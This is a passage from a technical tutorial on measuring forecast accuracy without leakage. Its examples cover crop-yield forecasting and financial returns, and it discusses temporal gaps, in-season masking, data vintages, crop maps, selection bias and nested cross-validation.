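| Maize, LPJmL | 34.1 | −0.31 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Maize, TabICL | 24.2 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Wheat, trend | 18.3 | 0.03 | 0.73 | −0.46 |
| Wheat, LPJmL | 23.5 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Wheat, TabDPT | 15.9 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.22 |

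Every model did better on places than on years. For maize, the trend's forecasts had an error close to TabICL's but tended to move in the wrong direction from one year to the next. For wheat, LPJmL followed the good and bad years best but had the largest error of the three.

A pooled score hides this because most of the variation in yields is between places. Suppose district averages vary with a standard deviation of 2 tonnes per hectare, and each district's yield varies around its own average by 1 tonne from year to year. A model that predicts every district's average, every year, then has a pooled R² of about

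2² / (2² + 1²) = 0.8.

It would score 0.8 without distinguishing a drought from a good season, which is the main thing a ministry wants from an early forecast. Asif and colleagues found much the same with wheat yields from 36 districts in Punjab over 13 seasons. Most of the variation was between districts, and each district's average plus a common trend predicted yields as well as the machine-learning models did.

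Leaving a year out also distorts the correlation between forecast and observed yields across years. If a district's n yields add up to S, the average of all seasons except season t is (S − yₜ)/(n − 1), which falls as the held-out yield yₜ rises. A baseline that forecasts this average therefore has a correlation of exactly −1 with the district's observed yields, whatever the weather was. Walk-forward tests have a weaker version of this effect, because a good year raises the average used to forecast later years. This may explain part of the trend baseline's negative correlations. A safer measure of skill between years is the percentage by which a model reduces the squared error of the district-average forecast.

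### The same models under three splits

*YieldSAT* (Miranda, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of split matters for crop models. The dataset contains yields recorded by combine harvesters on 2,173 fields in Argentina, Brazil, Uruguay and Germany between 2016 and 2024. The team scored the same models using three kinds of split. The first divided the fields at random into ten parts, keeping all the pixels of a field together. The second left out one region at a time, where a region means the fields of one farmer or local data provider. The third left out one year at a time.

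The full results on the YieldSAT website include the following whole-field R² values for 3D-ConvLSTM, a neural network that takes a season's sequence of satellite images as input.

| Fields | Random split | New region | New year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, maize | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Argentina, soybean | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Argentina, wheat | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Brazil, maize | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
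| Brazil, soybean | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Brazil, wheat | 0.73 | 0.47 | −0.06 |
| Germany, rapeseed | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Germany, wheat | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Uruguay, soybean | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

The random split gave the highest score in all nine rows. Scores were lower in new years than in new regions in seven of them, though by only 0.01 for Brazilian soybean. In Germany, scores were lower in new regions. On Argentine soybean, a simpler network, LSTM, had an R² of 0.72 under the random split, 0.64 in new regions and 0.50 in new years. Its typical errors were 0.64, 0.72 and 0.85 tonnes per hectare, respectively.

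The split can also change which model looks best. On Argentine maize, 3D-ConvLSTM and AFF, a network that adds weather, soil and terrain to the images, both scored 0.84 under the random split. In new years, AFF scored 0.33 and 3D-ConvLSTM scored 0.61. AFF's R² had a standard deviation of 10.45 across years, so in at least one year it did far worse than a constant forecast of that year's average yield. On Argentine soybean, however, AFF was ahead under all three splits.

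Even the lowest of these scores may be too high for some uses. In the new-year test, the model trains on data from the same farms, including data from later years. In the new-region test, it trains on other farms in the same years. Neither test measures how well a model would do on a new farm next year, the case represented by the corner block of 80 district-seasons in the maize example.

### Gaps around a test block

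Holding out a block of time isn't quite enough when each outcome is measured over a period. Suppose an investor predicts each day how much a share will gain over the next 20 trading days. The outcome for day t covers days t + 1 to t + 20, so the outcomes for two consecutive days have 19 days in common. If daily returns are independent, outcomes d days apart have a correlation of (20 − d)/20, for d up to 20.

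Li measured the effect on 3,000 days of random returns, where there was nothing to predict. A nearest-neighbour model took four moving averages of past returns as inputs. The score was the correlation between predictions and outcomes, which should have been zero.

| Split | Measured correlation |
|---|---|
| Five random parts | 0.318 |
| Five contiguous blocks | 0.004 |
| Five contiguous blocks with 20-day gaps | 0.000 |
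| Walk-forward with 20-day gaps | 0.017 |

The 0.017 is within about one standard error of zero. Contiguous blocks removed nearly all the false skill here because each block was 600 days long, and only the days near its ends were close to training days. Shorter blocks have a larger share of their days near the ends, so gaps between training and held-out data matter more for them.

To work out the gap, take a test block of days 1,000 to 1,249. Its outcomes cover days 1,001 to 1,269.

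- Before the block, training samples from days 981 to 999 have outcomes that run into day 1,001 or beyond. The outcome for day 980 ends on day 1,000, the first forecast date, and is known only if the investor waits until the market closes. The safe choice is to remove days 980 to 999.
- After the block, samples from days 1,250 to 1,268 have outcomes that begin on or before day 1,269, so they must go too.

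A walk-forward test needs a gap only before the block. *4Cast Lab* (2026), which describes a free forecasting application, points out that without this gap, the last training outcomes would not yet have been observed on the first forecast date. It removes 19 samples in this example, one fewer than the length of the outcome, because it counts an outcome that ends on the forecast date as known. Users of the application have to set this gap themselves.

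Inputs computed from past data can require a further gap after the test block. If one input is the average return over the past 60 days, its value on day 1,270 still includes 59 days that belong to test outcomes. The input is free of those days only from day 1,329. Jahangiry's teaching page *Time Series Cross Validation* gives this reason for leaving an extra buffer after each test block. A walk-forward test doesn't need the buffer because it has no training data after the test block.

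A test input can legitimately look back into the training period before the block, since the investor would have those prices. Some researchers leave a longer gap anyway. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) uses inputs that look back up to 60 trading days and leaves 140 days before each test block. It requires the gap to exceed the sum of the look-back, the forecast horizon and the time needed to confirm an event. This keeps training and test samples from sharing any data, but it also withholds recent data that a real forecaster could use. The test can therefore be harder than the real task, as it can be with an oversized spatial buffer.

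If some of the training data comes after the test period, the test is not a forecast, even with a gap between the two. *Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data* (2022) removed five days on each side of its test blocks, but still listed as a disadvantage that some test data came before the training data. Gaps remove shared days and short-lived correlations. But if the market changed permanently after the test period, a model trained on data from after the change has already adapted to it.

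In the maize example, a walk-forward test needs no gap if the statistics office has published last October's yields by 1 July. Leave-one-year-out needs a gap if past yields are among the inputs. If the model uses the average of the previous three yields, the harvest of season 9 is part of the inputs for seasons 10, 11 and 12, so the developers must drop those three seasons from training when they test season 9. For this reason, *Can Machine Learning Forecast Rice Yields in Data-Constrained Settings?* (2026), a study of Sierra Leone, used a walk-forward test rather than random splits.

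### How few years there are

That study had only seven test years, from 2018 to 2024. The 63-dataset benchmark had five per country, and YieldSAT's Argentine soybean fields cover six years. Thousands of regions or millions of pixels don't make up for having so few years, because they all share the same seasons. Daily tests with overlapping outcomes have a similar problem. If each outcome spans 20 days, 250 test days contain only about 12 separate periods.

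An uncertainty interval should therefore treat the year as the unit. Asif and colleagues did this by resampling whole years. In the 63-dataset benchmark, the significance tests resample countries, so they indicate whether a result would hold in other countries but not whether it would hold in another five years. With very few years, resampling gives intervals that are too narrow, and a t-interval on the yearly errors is safer:

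mean error ± t · s/√n,

where s is the standard deviation of the yearly errors, n is the number of years and t is a multiplier that grows as n shrinks. For a 95% interval, t is 2.1 with 16 years and 3.2 with four. The formula assumes that the years are independent and their errors roughly normal, which nobody can check with four of them.

Suppose the maize model's errors in seasons 17 to 20 are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.5 tonnes per hectare. The mean is 0.9, and the interval runs from about 0.25 to 1.55. There is also about a two-thirds chance that four test seasons would not include a drought of the kind that comes once in ten years on average, and the ministry would then have no evidence of how the model performs in such a drought.

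Comparisons between models can be much more precise, because a bad season usually raises the errors of all of them. If the trend baseline's errors in the same four seasons are 0.8, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.7, the model's errors are smaller by 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. The mean difference is 0.175, with an interval of about 0.10 to 0.25. The developers could then tell the ministry with some confidence that the model beats the trend, but they could give only a rough idea of how far off next October's forecast will be.

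## Hiding what was not yet known on the forecast date

A walk-forward test keeps later harvests out of the training set, but later information can still get in through the inputs for the test season. For example, if developers give a July forecast the whole season's mean rainfall, that mean includes August's rain.

In-season masking prevents this by hiding every input from the current season that had not been observed and published by the forecast date. Most of the work is identifying these inputs, because many datasets contain later information that their time stamps don't reveal.

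### How much a leak through the inputs can add

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Alpha Disappears*, measured the effect of such leaks in finance. They used daily prices and trading volumes from 2010 to 2024 for 439 large US companies and 186 Chinese ones. For each test year from 2016 to 2024, they trained models only on earlier data. The six model families were a fixed momentum rule that ranks shares by their return over the past 20 days, ridge regression (a linear model that keeps its coefficients small), LightGBM (boosted decision trees) and three kinds of neural network. Each day, a simulated portfolio held equal amounts of the top-scoring tenth of the shares.

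The main measure was the Sharpe ratio, or return per unit of risk:

Sharpe ratio = √252 · mean(R) / sd(R),

where R is the portfolio's daily return after trading costs, sd is the standard deviation and 252 is the number of trading days in a year.

In the clean version, the model used information up to the close of day t, and the portfolio bought at the next morning's opening price. Zhang and colleagues then changed one rule at a time. They kept the data, the yearly split, the model settings and the trading costs fixed, so any change in the Sharpe ratio came from that rule. They tried five changes:

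- **Centred averages:** rolling averages and similar statistics for day t include data up to day t + 3.
- **Same-day open:** the model uses all of day t's prices, including the close, but the portfolio buys at that morning's opening price.
- **Same-day close:** the portfolio buys at the closing price of day t, which is also one of the model's inputs.
- **Global normalisation:** the mean and standard deviation used to rescale each input come from all years instead of the training set alone.
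- **Future correlations:** the model links similar companies using correlations that extend 126 trading days past the start of the month.

The table gives the clean Sharpe ratio and the change each rule caused for some of the models that forecast returns five days ahead. The Transformer and LSTM are neural networks that take a sequence of past days as input.

| Market and model | Clean | Centred averages | Same-day open | Same-day close | Global normalisation | Future correlations |
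|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, momentum | 0.49 | 0.00 | +5.41 | +0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| US, ridge | 0.68 | +19.43 | +21.65 | −0.03 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| US, LightGBM | 0.57 | +20.11 | +22.83 | −0.03 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| US, Transformer | −0.20 | +9.19 | +6.09 | +0.41 | +0.38 | +0.26 |
| China, ridge | 0.84 | +21.70 | +26.16 | −0.16 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| China, LSTM | 0.43 | +10.31 | +7.64 | −0.07 | −0.14 | −0.23 |

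Centred averages add so much to the ridge model's score because they include future returns. If a five-day average extends three days ahead, three of its five returns lie in the future, including the return on the day the portfolio earns its profit. The model can then score well just by learning to prefer shares with a high average. The momentum rule doesn't use these averages, so its score didn't change. Same-day opening prices did raise its score by 5.41, because the 20 price changes used in its ranking then include the one on the day of the trade.

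Global normalisation replaces an input x with (x − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation over all years. These two numbers are the same for every share on every day, so they carry almost no information about which share will rise tomorrow. In a linear model, the coefficient adjusts to offset a different σ, and a different μ shifts all predictions by the same amount. Neither changes the order of the shares, which is all the portfolio depends on. The ridge penalty does depend on the scale of the inputs, but it hardly matters with hundreds of thousands of training cases. Decision trees split on the order of input values, so rescaling barely affects them. Some of the neural networks' scores rose and others fell, perhaps partly because each network made only one pass through its training data.

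Some statistics computed from all years still leak test data into the model. For example, a district's average yield over all 20 seasons includes the harvest that the model is supposed to forecast.

Buying at the same day's close is also impossible, since the closing price isn't known until trading ends. Doing so added little to the score because that price is almost no help in predicting what happens afterwards. Using information before it is available therefore doesn't always inflate the score, but developers can't tell in advance when it will.

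The two large effects were stable. For the five trained model families, centred averages raised the Sharpe ratio in all nine test years, and same-day opening prices did so in every case except one year for the US LSTM. These leaks are easy to notice because a Sharpe ratio of 20 is absurd for a real portfolio, but a leak that raised the ratio from 0.7 to 1.2 would be much harder to spot.

The benchmark doesn't measure how leaks combine. Zhang and colleagues also fixed the list of companies in advance instead of reconstructing each index's membership on every date, so even the clean scores may benefit from hindsight. Leaks in crop forecasts should usually have less effect than the largest ones here, because August's rain only partly determines the yield.

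### Cutting the inputs at the forecast date

Developers can apply in-season masking as follows.

1. Fix the forecast date T.
2. For every value of every input, find the last day it covers and the day on which the provider published it.
3. Remove every value published after T. If the provider revised a value, keep the latest version that was out by T.
4. Recompute every derived feature, such as a total, average, peak or filled gap, from what remains.
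5. Cut the training seasons in the same way, using the same calendar date and the same delays.

In CY-Bench, the public dataset of maize and wheat yields, the notation for such a cut is

X_sos:T = (x_sos, x_sos+1, …, x_T),

where sos is the start of the season and each x holds one time step of weather, soil moisture and satellite data. The series may also begin 60 or 90 days before sowing. With z for fixed inputs such as soil properties and θ̂ for the fitted parameters, the yield forecast is

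Ŷ = f(X_sos:T, z; θ̂).

This definition cuts by observation date, but a forecaster can use only what has been published. The weather inputs come from AgERA5, a global record of daily farm weather, and Kallenberg and colleagues put its delay at about two weeks. Their formula doesn't subtract this delay. A forecast with T set to 1 July therefore uses weather up to 1 July, which forecasters would not have until about 15 July. For an input j with a publication delay of dⱼ days, the series should end earlier:

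X_sos:T−dⱼ.

With a 14-day delay, the last usable weather data are from 17 June. The developers could instead keep the full series and call the result a 15 July forecast.

Recomputing the features matters because a monthly summary can include days after T. The CY-Bench software can count the days in each month when the temperature exceeded 35 °C. If the developers make that count first and then keep every month that began before T, the June figure includes heat from the last 13 days of the month. They should count hot days from 1 to 17 June only, in every training season as well as the forecast season. If they shorten the count only in the forecast season, the model learns from 30-day counts and then receives a 17-day count, which makes almost any June look cool.

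A test may use weather forecasts for the days after the last observation, as a real forecaster could, provided the developers have the forecasts actually issued at the time. Using the observed weather instead would assume a perfect forecast. Kallenberg and colleagues left weather forecasts out of CY-Bench, partly because the evidence for their usefulness is mixed and partly because no equivalent forecasts exist for the satellite inputs. They also point out that weather forecasts have systematic errors that need correcting against past observations. In a test, those observations must also come from before the forecast date.

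### Values that change after publication

Clouds often block satellite images, so providers estimate the missing values from images taken on other days. *Global near real-time 500 m 10 d FPAR dataset* (Seguini, Klisch and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes smoothing, which uses images from before and after the date being estimated, from filtering, which uses only earlier ones. A smoothed value for late June may therefore depend on images from July and August, even though it is dated June. The centred averages in the finance benchmark use later data in the same way.

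Their dataset measures fPAR, the share of the light usable for photosynthesis that green leaves absorb. It provides six versions of each 10-day value. The initial estimate appears immediately after the period ends, four updates follow at 10-day intervals, and the final version comes 90 days after the initial one. Each version is a data vintage, meaning the dataset as it stood on a given day. A forecaster on 1 July has these:

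| Period covered | Version available on 1 July |
|---|---|
| Up to 31 March | Final |
| 1 April to 20 May | Fourth update |
| 21 to 31 May | Third update |
| 1 to 10 June | Second update |
| 11 to 20 June | First update |
| 21 to 30 June | Initial estimate |

The initial estimate can be far off. In one example from early 2022, it was much too high, but the first update brought it close to the final value. On average, the second update was a good approximation of the final value.

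For dates before July 2023, Seguini and colleagues created the earlier versions by running the filter without later images. This lets developers test on past seasons with realistic data, although a little hindsight remains. When clear images are scarce, the filter limits how far fPAR may rise or fall between periods, based on the largest changes at that pixel and time of year between 2003 and 2021. Suppose a drought in 2012 caused the steepest fall on record. The reconstructed 2012 data would show the full fall, because 2012 helped to set the limit, but a system running at the time might have shown a smaller one.

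CY-Bench uses this fPAR dataset but doesn't specify which of the six versions, so developers who want a true July forecast have to choose the versions themselves. They also need to check each provider's schedule. According to HYGEOS's *New CLMS global vegetation properties products*, the European Copernicus programme issues its own vegetation estimates within 48 hours of the end of each 10-day period, then revises them after one, two and six further periods.

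Training data should have the same vintage as the data the model will receive. Suppose late-June fPAR varies between seasons with a variance of 1, and the initial estimate adds an independent error with a variance of 0.5. In a simple regression, the best coefficient for the initial estimate is 1/(1 + 0.5), or two-thirds, of the best coefficient for the final value. A model trained on final values would therefore give too much weight to every initial estimate it received in July. Testing the model on final values would not detect this problem.

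Official yields are also published in successive versions. Sabo, Meroni and colleagues (2025) report in *From Rows to Yields* that South Africa's final figures come out in the calendar year after the harvest. They forecast maize, soybean and sunflower yields in early April, about three-quarters of the way through the season. They estimated each province's yield trend from only the previous 12 years, so the forecast year's own yield did not affect it. A strict replay of the forecast would also check whether the previous year's final figure had been published by early April.

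Developers should still score the forecast against the final yield, since that is what they want to predict. The date restriction applies to the inputs and, in a walk-forward test, to the past yields used for training.

A live forecast avoids this problem because future data don't exist yet. Sabo and colleagues made live forecasts in April 2024 that differed from the official late-March forecasts by an average of 10% for maize and 22% for soybeans. In North West province, theirs were about 50% higher for both crops. The comparison covered only one season and used official estimates instead of final yields, so it is weak evidence about accuracy.

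### Season dates

A forecast date such as "thirty days before harvest" depends on the harvest date, which nobody knows for certain until the harvest. If developers count back from the actual harvest date, and crops ripen early in dry years, the number of days in the input series can reveal a drought. CY-Bench avoids this by using a fixed calendar with the usual start and end of the season in each place.

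Comparing fields by calendar date is less reliable when planting is late. In 2019, floods delayed planting in the midwestern United States by one to two months, so crops looked unusually sparse for the date. In *Resilient In-Season Crop Type Classification in Multispectral Satellite Observations*, Kerner, Sahajpal and colleagues (2020) instead compared fields at the same stage of growth. They used satellite greenness to find three dates for each pixel: when the crop greened up fastest, when it was greenest, and when it dried out fastest. They also gave their neural network the number of days between greening up and drying out, which helps to tell maize from soybeans.

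That number is available for a map made shortly before harvest, once the crop has dried out, but not for a forecast made on 1 July. The season's peak greenness may not be known by then either, because the crop may still be growing. The developers can use the highest greenness so far, if they also compute it only up to 1 July in every training season. They can also use the date the crop greened up, but only where the images available by 1 July were enough to identify it.

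### Crop maps

Developers compute a satellite input for a district's maize by averaging the pixels where maize grows. They find those pixels with a crop map, often called a crop mask, which is unrelated to in-season masking. A crop map made after the season can leak information even if every image in the average predates the forecast.

Suppose a district has 100 maize fields and drought destroys 20 of them in August. A crop map made from the whole season's images may miss those 20, since they look like bare ground by September. If developers then use the map to choose which fields to average in the June images, the average covers only the 80 that will survive. The official yield may also cover only harvested fields, so the June average would be limited to the fields counted in October, which no one could have identified in June. The mapped area also leaks future information, because a sudden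 drop in it shows that crops failed.

A crop map made during the season avoids look-ahead bias only if it was ready by the forecast date. Kerner and colleagues trained their network on data from 2017 and 2018 and used it to map maize, soybeans and everything else in northern Illinois in 2019. The results matched a US government map, which itself contains some errors, on 82.8% of pixels by mid-season, which they define as July to September, and on 85.4% before harvest. Even the mid-season map would generally come too late for a forecast on 1 July.

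A map from the previous season is available in time, but crop rotation can make it badly wrong. Most fields in Kerner's study area alternate between maize and soybeans, so last year's maize map would mainly mark this year's soybean fields. A map from two years ago would be more accurate. Developers can also use larger squares and weight each one by its maize share in an earlier season. In a square with hundreds of fields, those switching to maize roughly balance those switching away from it, so the share changes little from year to year. The signal from these squares mixes several crops, but it contains no information from later in the season.

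Sabo and colleagues accepted a similar mixture in South Africa by using a single maize map for maize, soybeans and sunflowers, which farmers grow in the same areas and usually rotate. They suggest this may partly explain why their models didn't significantly beat the simple baselines for sunflowers, which occupy only 13% of the cropped area.

CY-Bench uses one static map for every season from 2003 to 2023. The map dates from the 2020s, so it wasn't available for most of those forecasts. Because it selects the same pixels every year, it can't reveal whether a particular season was good or bad, but it can leak slower changes. For example, if farmers had stopped growing maize on poor land by the 2020s, the map would exclude that land from the 2005 average too.

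Kallenberg and colleagues tested how much a static map matters in more than 12,000 regions. They found that yearly changes in a coarser crop map caused a median of about 2% as much variation in fPAR as the plants themselves did. If that is right, developers lose little at this scale by avoiding a current-season map.

The 2% may be too low where farmers rotate crops. To isolate the effect of the map, the team held each place's fPAR at its long-term average. A field that alternates between maize and soybeans has an average that blends the two, so moving the map from one such field to its neighbour changes almost nothing in this test. In any single July, though, the maize and soybean fields could have quite different fPAR. The coarser map also had cells of about 10 km, and much of the difference between rotated fields would average out within each cell.

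A static or earlier map is still safer for a forecasting test. Developers should use a current-season map only if they have the version that existed on the forecast date, for every season they train or test on.

### Forecasts through the season

A ministry may want a new forecast every month as more data arrive. Mello, Kumar and Sperandio Nascimento (2026), in *An Input-Frugal Deep Learning Framework for Weather-Driven National Crop-Yield Forecasting*, tested monthly forecasts on 20 seasons of Brazilian soybeans, from 2001/02 to 2020/21. Their Transformer used monthly AgERA5 weather, the year, and a label for each municipality's soil and climate region. They trained six versions, each with a different weather cut-off. The first used only September's weather, the second added October's, and so on up to February. They tested each version by leaving out one year at a time, then combined the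 municipal forecasts into a national yield.

The table gives the typical error (RMSE) of the national forecast and how much lower it was than the error of a simple baseline, the average of the previous five national yields. The last column adds AgERA5's two-week delay, which Mello and colleagues don't account for.

| Weather used up to the end of | Error (kg per hectare) | Reduction from baseline | Earliest possible forecast |
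|---|---|---|---|
| September | 251 | 12.6% | Mid-October |
| October | 278 | 3.2% | Mid-November |
| November | 219 | 23.7% | Mid-December |
| December | 220 | 23.3% | Mid-January |
| January | 173 | 39.6% | Mid-February |
| February | 146 | 49.0% | Mid-March |

Because of this delay, a forecaster on 1 February would not yet have all of January's weather and would have to use the December version, with an error of 220 instead of 173. The February version would not be available until mid-March, and Mello and colleagues note that most of the national harvest is over by February.

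The paper's abstract describes the improvement as monotonic, but the error rose in October and was flat in December. With only 20 test years, differences of this size could be due to chance.

The gains in the earliest months may not come from weather at all. Brazilian yields were rising, so an average of the past five years tends to be too low. In the full-season comparison, the baseline had an error of 285 kg and was too low by 152 kg on average. Correcting that bias would reduce its error to

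√(285² − 152²) ≈ 241 kg,

which is lower than the model's error in September or October. The correction uses hindsight, but so did the model, because leave-one-year-out testing trained it on later years. These figures therefore don't show that weather up to the end of October improves on a forecast that follows the trend.

Mello and colleagues also kept harvested area out of their monthly forecasts, because nobody knows it before the harvest. They had used it to weight municipal forecasts when combining them in the full-season test, and for the monthly forecasts they used planted area instead. The full-season and February versions use the same months of weather, and their errors were 149 and 146 kg, so the switch made little difference. The planted areas still came from the annual survey that reports the yields. A strict test would use the planting estimates that existed on each forecast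 date.

Developers can train a single model on randomly shortened seasons instead of training one model per forecast date. Each time the model trains on a season, the software picks a random cut-off date, hides all data after it and adds the cut-off date as an input. The finished model can make a forecast on any date.

Separate models are easier to check because the September version has no inputs for later months, so weather from those months can't enter by accident. But each model has to learn the effect of September's weather from the same few seasons, and the forecasts can jump from month to month simply because the models differ. A single model can apply what it learns about September to every cut-off, which may help when records are short. However, fitting all the dates together may make it less accurate on the one that matters most.

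Random shortening creates two leakage risks. The model needs some value in place of the hidden months, but the season's own average contains information about the hidden weather. Developers should instead use averages from the training seasons and mark the values as missing. All shortened copies of a season must also stay on the same side of the split, like the duplicated yields in the Punjab table.

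With either method, developers should report the error for each forecast date separately, because an average over all dates would make the early forecasts look better than they are. For a ministry that issues only a July forecast, one model trained for that date is the simpler choice.

### The 1 July maize forecast, input by input

Suppose farmers in the maize example sow in early April and the developers use inputs like those in CY-Bench. The developers would treat each input as follows.

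| Input | Latest information on 1 July | What the developers do |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, rain and sunshine | 17 June, with a two-week delay | Remove 18 to 30 June and recompute all June features, in every season |
| Soil moisture | Depends on the provider's delay | Look up the delay and cut the series to match; leave the input out if they can't establish it |
| fPAR | Initial estimate for 21 to 30 June | Use the version of each value available on 1 July, in training seasons too |
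| Eight-day greenness images | The last eight-day period published by 1 July | Check which day the date stamp refers to |
| Soil properties | Fixed | Keep them |
| Crop map | An earlier season's map | Use that map or a static one, never a map made after the harvest |
| Season dates | Usual sowing and harvest dates | Leave out the actual harvest date, season length and final peak greenness |
| Past yields | Last October's, if already published | Use the figures as they stood on 1 July and fit any trend to earlier seasons only |
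| Area used to combine districts | Planting estimates | Don't use harvested area |
| July weather, if included | Forecasts issued by 1 July | Use archived forecasts, never the observed weather |

The eight-day images need care because providers date them differently. If the date marks the first day of the period, an image dated 26 June contains observations up to 3 July and must be excluded. Seguini and colleagues found no reference date in the satellite products they used, so they assigned the last day of each period, or the second-to-last day for one satellite.

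After masking, the weather series covers 78 of the 91 days from 1 April to 30 June, but the initial fPAR estimates run to the end of June. The model's most recent information therefore comes from its least reliable satellite values, which is another reason to train it on initial estimates.

The developers can use the one-switch design to measure how much the missing 13 days of weather data affect the forecast error. They score the masked model on the validation seasons, then retrain and score it with the weather up to 30 June and everything else unchanged. If the error falls sharply, the ministry could look for a faster source of weather data or issue its forecast in mid-July, but if it hardly changes, the delay doesn't matter. Before relying on either score, the developers should alter the data from after the forecast date and confirm that the masked forecasts don't change, a test described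 in the section on checking for leaks.

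## Tuning a model without the test region

After masking the maize forecast's inputs, its developers still have to choose its settings, such as the depth of its decision trees. Suppose they try 20 settings, score each on the test region and keep the best. The best setting's score then contains selection bias, even though no test case entered the training set. A short calculation gives the size of this bias.

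### How far the best score exceeds the truth

Suppose K candidates all have the same true accuracy p, and the developers score each one on n independent test cases. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of

σ = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The measured accuracies are roughly normal, so candidate j scores p + σZⱼ, where Zⱼ is a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The winner is the candidate with the largest Zⱼ. If the candidates err independently of each other, the winner's score exceeds the truth on average by

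bias ≈ σ · c_K,

where c_K is the expected maximum of K independent standard normals. For 20 candidates, c_K is 1.87. If each is right 80% of the time, σ is 1.26 points with 1,000 test cases, and the bias is about 2.4 points. With 80 test cases, σ is 4.47 points and the bias is about 8.4, so the winner appears to be right more than 88% of the time.

Errors that the candidates share make the bias smaller. Let ρ be the correlation between any two candidates' scores. Each Zⱼ then has a shared part and a part of its own:

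Zⱼ = √ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · Vⱼ.

The shared luck U raises or lowers every candidate equally, so it has no effect on which one wins, and it averages out to zero. Only the Vⱼ contribute to the bias, which becomes

bias ≈ σ · c_K · √(1 − ρ).

A correlation of 0.75 halves it. The table gives the bias in percentage points at a true accuracy of 80%.

| Candidates | c_K | 1,000 cases, independent errors | 80 cases, independent errors | 80 cases, correlation 0.75 |
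|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.5 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.4 | 8.4 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.2 | 11.2 | 5.6 |

The normal approximation slightly overstates the bias, because an accuracy can't exceed 100%. In the example by Baygin and colleagues, with 50 versions at 86% accuracy, the approximation gives a winning score of 91.5%, while the exact figure is 91.2%.

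Candidates also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of τ and the errors in their scores are independent, the winner's expected lead over the average candidate is c_K · √(τ² + σ²). A share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of that lead is real, and the rest is bias. With 20 candidates and a τ of 2 points, a test on 80 cases gives the winner a lead of 9.1 points, of which only 1.5 are real. With 1,000 cases, the lead is 4.4 points, of which 3.2 are real. A small test set therefore exaggerates the winner's score and also leads developers to choose a worse candidate.

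The maize test has few independent cases, since all districts share the same four seasons. In the earlier example, the model's errors in those seasons were 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.5 tonnes per hectare, which gives their mean a standard error of 0.20. Suppose the developers had picked that model from 20 equally good candidates by its score in those seasons. Even with a correlation of 0.95 between candidates, the winner would on average look better than it is by

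0.20 · 1.87 · √0.05 ≈ 0.085 tonnes per hectare.

That is about half of the 0.175 by which the model beat the trend.

Chakravarty's crop study has this problem because it chose settings by their scores on left-out farm regions. Developers who picked the best soybean setting using the Eastern Uplands' own yields would report an R² of 0.74, but a setting chosen without those yields could have scored anywhere from 0.57 to 0.74.

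### Nested cross-validation

To keep the test region out of tuning, developers can choose settings using a validation set or cross-validation within the development data. Selection also inflates the chosen model's validation score, so developers shouldn't report that score as the model's accuracy. If they have a test region, they can score the chosen model there once. If they can't spare one, they can use nested cross-validation, which runs the whole search inside a second cross-validation.

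According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, the statistician Stone was the first to clearly separate the two uses of cross-validation, which he called "cross-validatory choice" and "cross-validatory assessment". In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) measured the bias that arises when researchers use one run for both. They generated random datasets in which the two classes did not differ, so no classifier could beat guessing on new cases. They tuned two kinds of classifier to minimise the cross-validated error, then compared this minimum with the error on independent data. They also tested a nested version, which considerably reduced the bias, according to Sebastian Raschka's tutorial *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*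 (2018).

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, argue that a score used to choose models needs low variance at least as much as it needs to be unbiased. A bias that is the same for all candidates does not change their ranking, but a search can overfit a noisy score, much as a model can overfit its training set, and so favor a worse model. The risk grows with less data and more settings.

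Nested cross-validation works as follows.

1. Divide the development data into A outer folds and set one aside.
2. Divide the remaining data into B inner folds. Train each of the K candidates on all but one inner fold and score it on that fold, until every inner fold has served once.
3. Pick the candidate with the best average inner score. Fix a rule for ties in advance, such as taking the simpler one.
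4. Retrain that candidate on everything outside the outer fold, then predict the outer fold once.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other outer folds, and compute the final score from the pooled outer predictions.

Every step that learns from the data, including scaling, filling gaps and selecting features, has to happen inside these loops. Baygin and colleagues illustrate this with a constructed example of 60 cases, each with 10,000 inputs of pure noise and a random label. If developers first pick the inputs that best match all 60 labels and then cross-validate the classifier, they get an accuracy of 93.3%. If they select the inputs inside the inner loop, they get 51.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

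The outer folds may have different settings, so the final score measures the tuning procedure rather than one particular model. To get a model to use, the developers repeat the inner search on all the development data, then train the final model on that data with the best settings. If the chosen settings differ widely between outer folds, there is probably too little data to choose them reliably.

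The procedure requires A(BK + 1) rounds of training for A outer folds, B inner folds and K combinations of settings. Five settings with four possible values each give 1,024 combinations, so ten outer and five inner folds take 51,210 rounds. Trying 100 random combinations instead takes 5,010 rounds.

The extra work is unnecessary if the developers fixed everything in advance, or if they have a large enough test set and use it only once. It may also be unnecessary when the goal is to choose a model rather than report its accuracy. *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (2018) compared nested cross-validation with a flat version, which tunes each type of classifier and then compares the types using the same folds. It found the flat version good enough for most such choices. The flat score is still unsuitable for reporting accuracy,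 because picking the model with the best score tends to favor scores that are too high. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026), a study of life outcomes, used five outer and five inner folds to avoid this "winner's curse".

### Monthly forecasts in Algeria

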